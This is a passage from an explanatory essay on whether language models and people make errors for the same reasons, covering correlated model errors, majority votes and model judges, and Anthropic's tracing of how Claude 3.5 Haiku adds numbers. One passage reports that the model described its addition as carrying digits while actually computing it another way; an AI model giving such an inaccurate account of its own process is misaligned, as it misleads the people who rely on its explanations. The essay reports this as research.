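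Equal accuracy may have different causes too. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked people and six older models for the plurals of invented words such as "sottle". The models were about as accurate as people, but did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek. Pantelidou and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training text, using the number of speakers as a proxy, rather than to grammatical complexity. But both explanations predict the highest accuracy in English and the second highest in Spanish. They differ only on whether Catalan or Greek should come last, so four languages are too few to decide between them.

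### Errors that models share

Models share many errors with each other, even when different companies make them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on a four-option multiple-choice exam. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and similar designs.

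Agreement on wrong answers can mislead people who use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging others overrates weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

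Two models might give the same wrong answer because they learned the same misconception from the same text. But they may also agree because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 75% of mistaken solvers and the other two attract 15% and 10%, then two solvers who err independently will agree about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² ≈ 0.595). How often two people who miss the same question choose the same wrong answer would therefore be a better baseline than the one-in-three rate expected from picking among the wrong options at random.

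Models can also agree because of an option's position. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options for 24 models. The largest pattern in their errors, beyond overall skill, followed the option's letter rather than its content, and it came mostly from one small model that tended to choose certain letters. Measured agreement also depends on the measure used. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of cases where two models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out the cases where only one model errs, so it can be high for two models that seldom fail together.

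### An error without its cause

Language models can also learn human errors from people. Lampinen and colleagues describe two possible origins for content effects. Models may copy bad inferences from their training text. Or people and models may both develop these effects because believable conclusions are usually true, so relying on belief helps people in daily life and helps models predict text. Wrong answers to the stew problem are hard to explain by direct copying, because few people can have written one down, but a model could still have learned the general habit from human writing.

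*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, argues that a system can predict something well without working the same way. A programmer can predict what a Python program will print without translating it into processor instructions the way a computer does. Similarly, a model can predict what people write without thinking as they do. The post attributes similar errors to similar levels of skill, since many different processes can lead to a wrong answer. The argument is a sound objection to inferring a shared mechanism from good predictions, but it isn't evidence that the mechanisms differ.

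Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which they did differ. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a now outdated model, added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

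Anthropic's technical account, in its Transformer Circuits Thread, describes an experiment on the path that computes last digits. The component for 6 + 9 was also active when the model predicted the year 1995 in a journal citation. When the researchers replaced it with the component for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The tracing method captures only part of the model's computation, but this intervention is good evidence that the path affects the model's predictions.

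Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding. People misdescribe their own thinking too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, then said they had chosen it for its quality. So Claude resembles us in explaining itself falsely, though its method of addition is partly unlike ours.

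The two methods of addition could also produce the same mistake. A child who forgets to carry will say that 36 + 59 is 85. A system that combines an estimate with a last digit will also give 85 if its estimate is 89, because 85 is the closest number to 89 that ends in 5. Other sums would distinguish the two methods. The table shows the answers each method would give in this simplified picture.

| Sum | Right answer | Forgets to carry | Estimate is 6 too low | Estimate is 6 too high |
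|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 105 |
| 32 + 54 | 86 | 86 | 76 | 96 |

Forgetting to carry can only make an answer too small, and it can only happen in sums that require carrying. A poor estimate can make the answer to any sum too large or too small.

### How to establish a shared mechanism

To rule out copying, researchers could train a model on logically flawless text about an invented world where, say, all professors are students. If the model still accepted invalid arguments whose conclusions were true in that world, it could not have learned the error from people. A commenter on the LessWrong post proposes a similar test in which a person and an untrained network learn the same invented sequence, as sounds for the person and tokens for the network, to see whether the same parts surprise both. A match in either test would point to a common reason for the errors, though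 people and machines might still reach them by different steps.

A proposed mechanism should also predict new errors, including the particular wrong answers, on problems where rival mechanisms predict something else. Studdiford and Lupyan tested part of this on problems they had left out when fitting their predictions. Activity in the content-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy better than activity in the abstraction-sensitive heads did, which favours pattern matching over abstract models as an account of how people solve the problems. But each problem offered only two answers, so the test couldn't show whether the account also predicts which wrong answer people choose.

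Interventions would be even more convincing. LeGris and colleagues could limit the time people have for each puzzle, as they limited GPT-OSS's reasoning. If people and the model share a way of searching for rules, their mistaken rules should become simpler in the same order and on the same puzzles. Brain recordings could help test whether matching errors come with matching intermediate steps. Another commenter on the post lists many studies in which language models' internal activity predicts activity in the brain's language areas, but these studies again show only prediction, and they mostly concern understanding language rather than reasoning.

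Researchers would also have to specify which step they think people and machines share. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have memorised the sums of single digits, as most people have, and a person who misremembered 6 + 9 might make the same error as the model for the same reason. The model does the rest of the calculation differently from people, so an error there could look like a person's but have a different cause.
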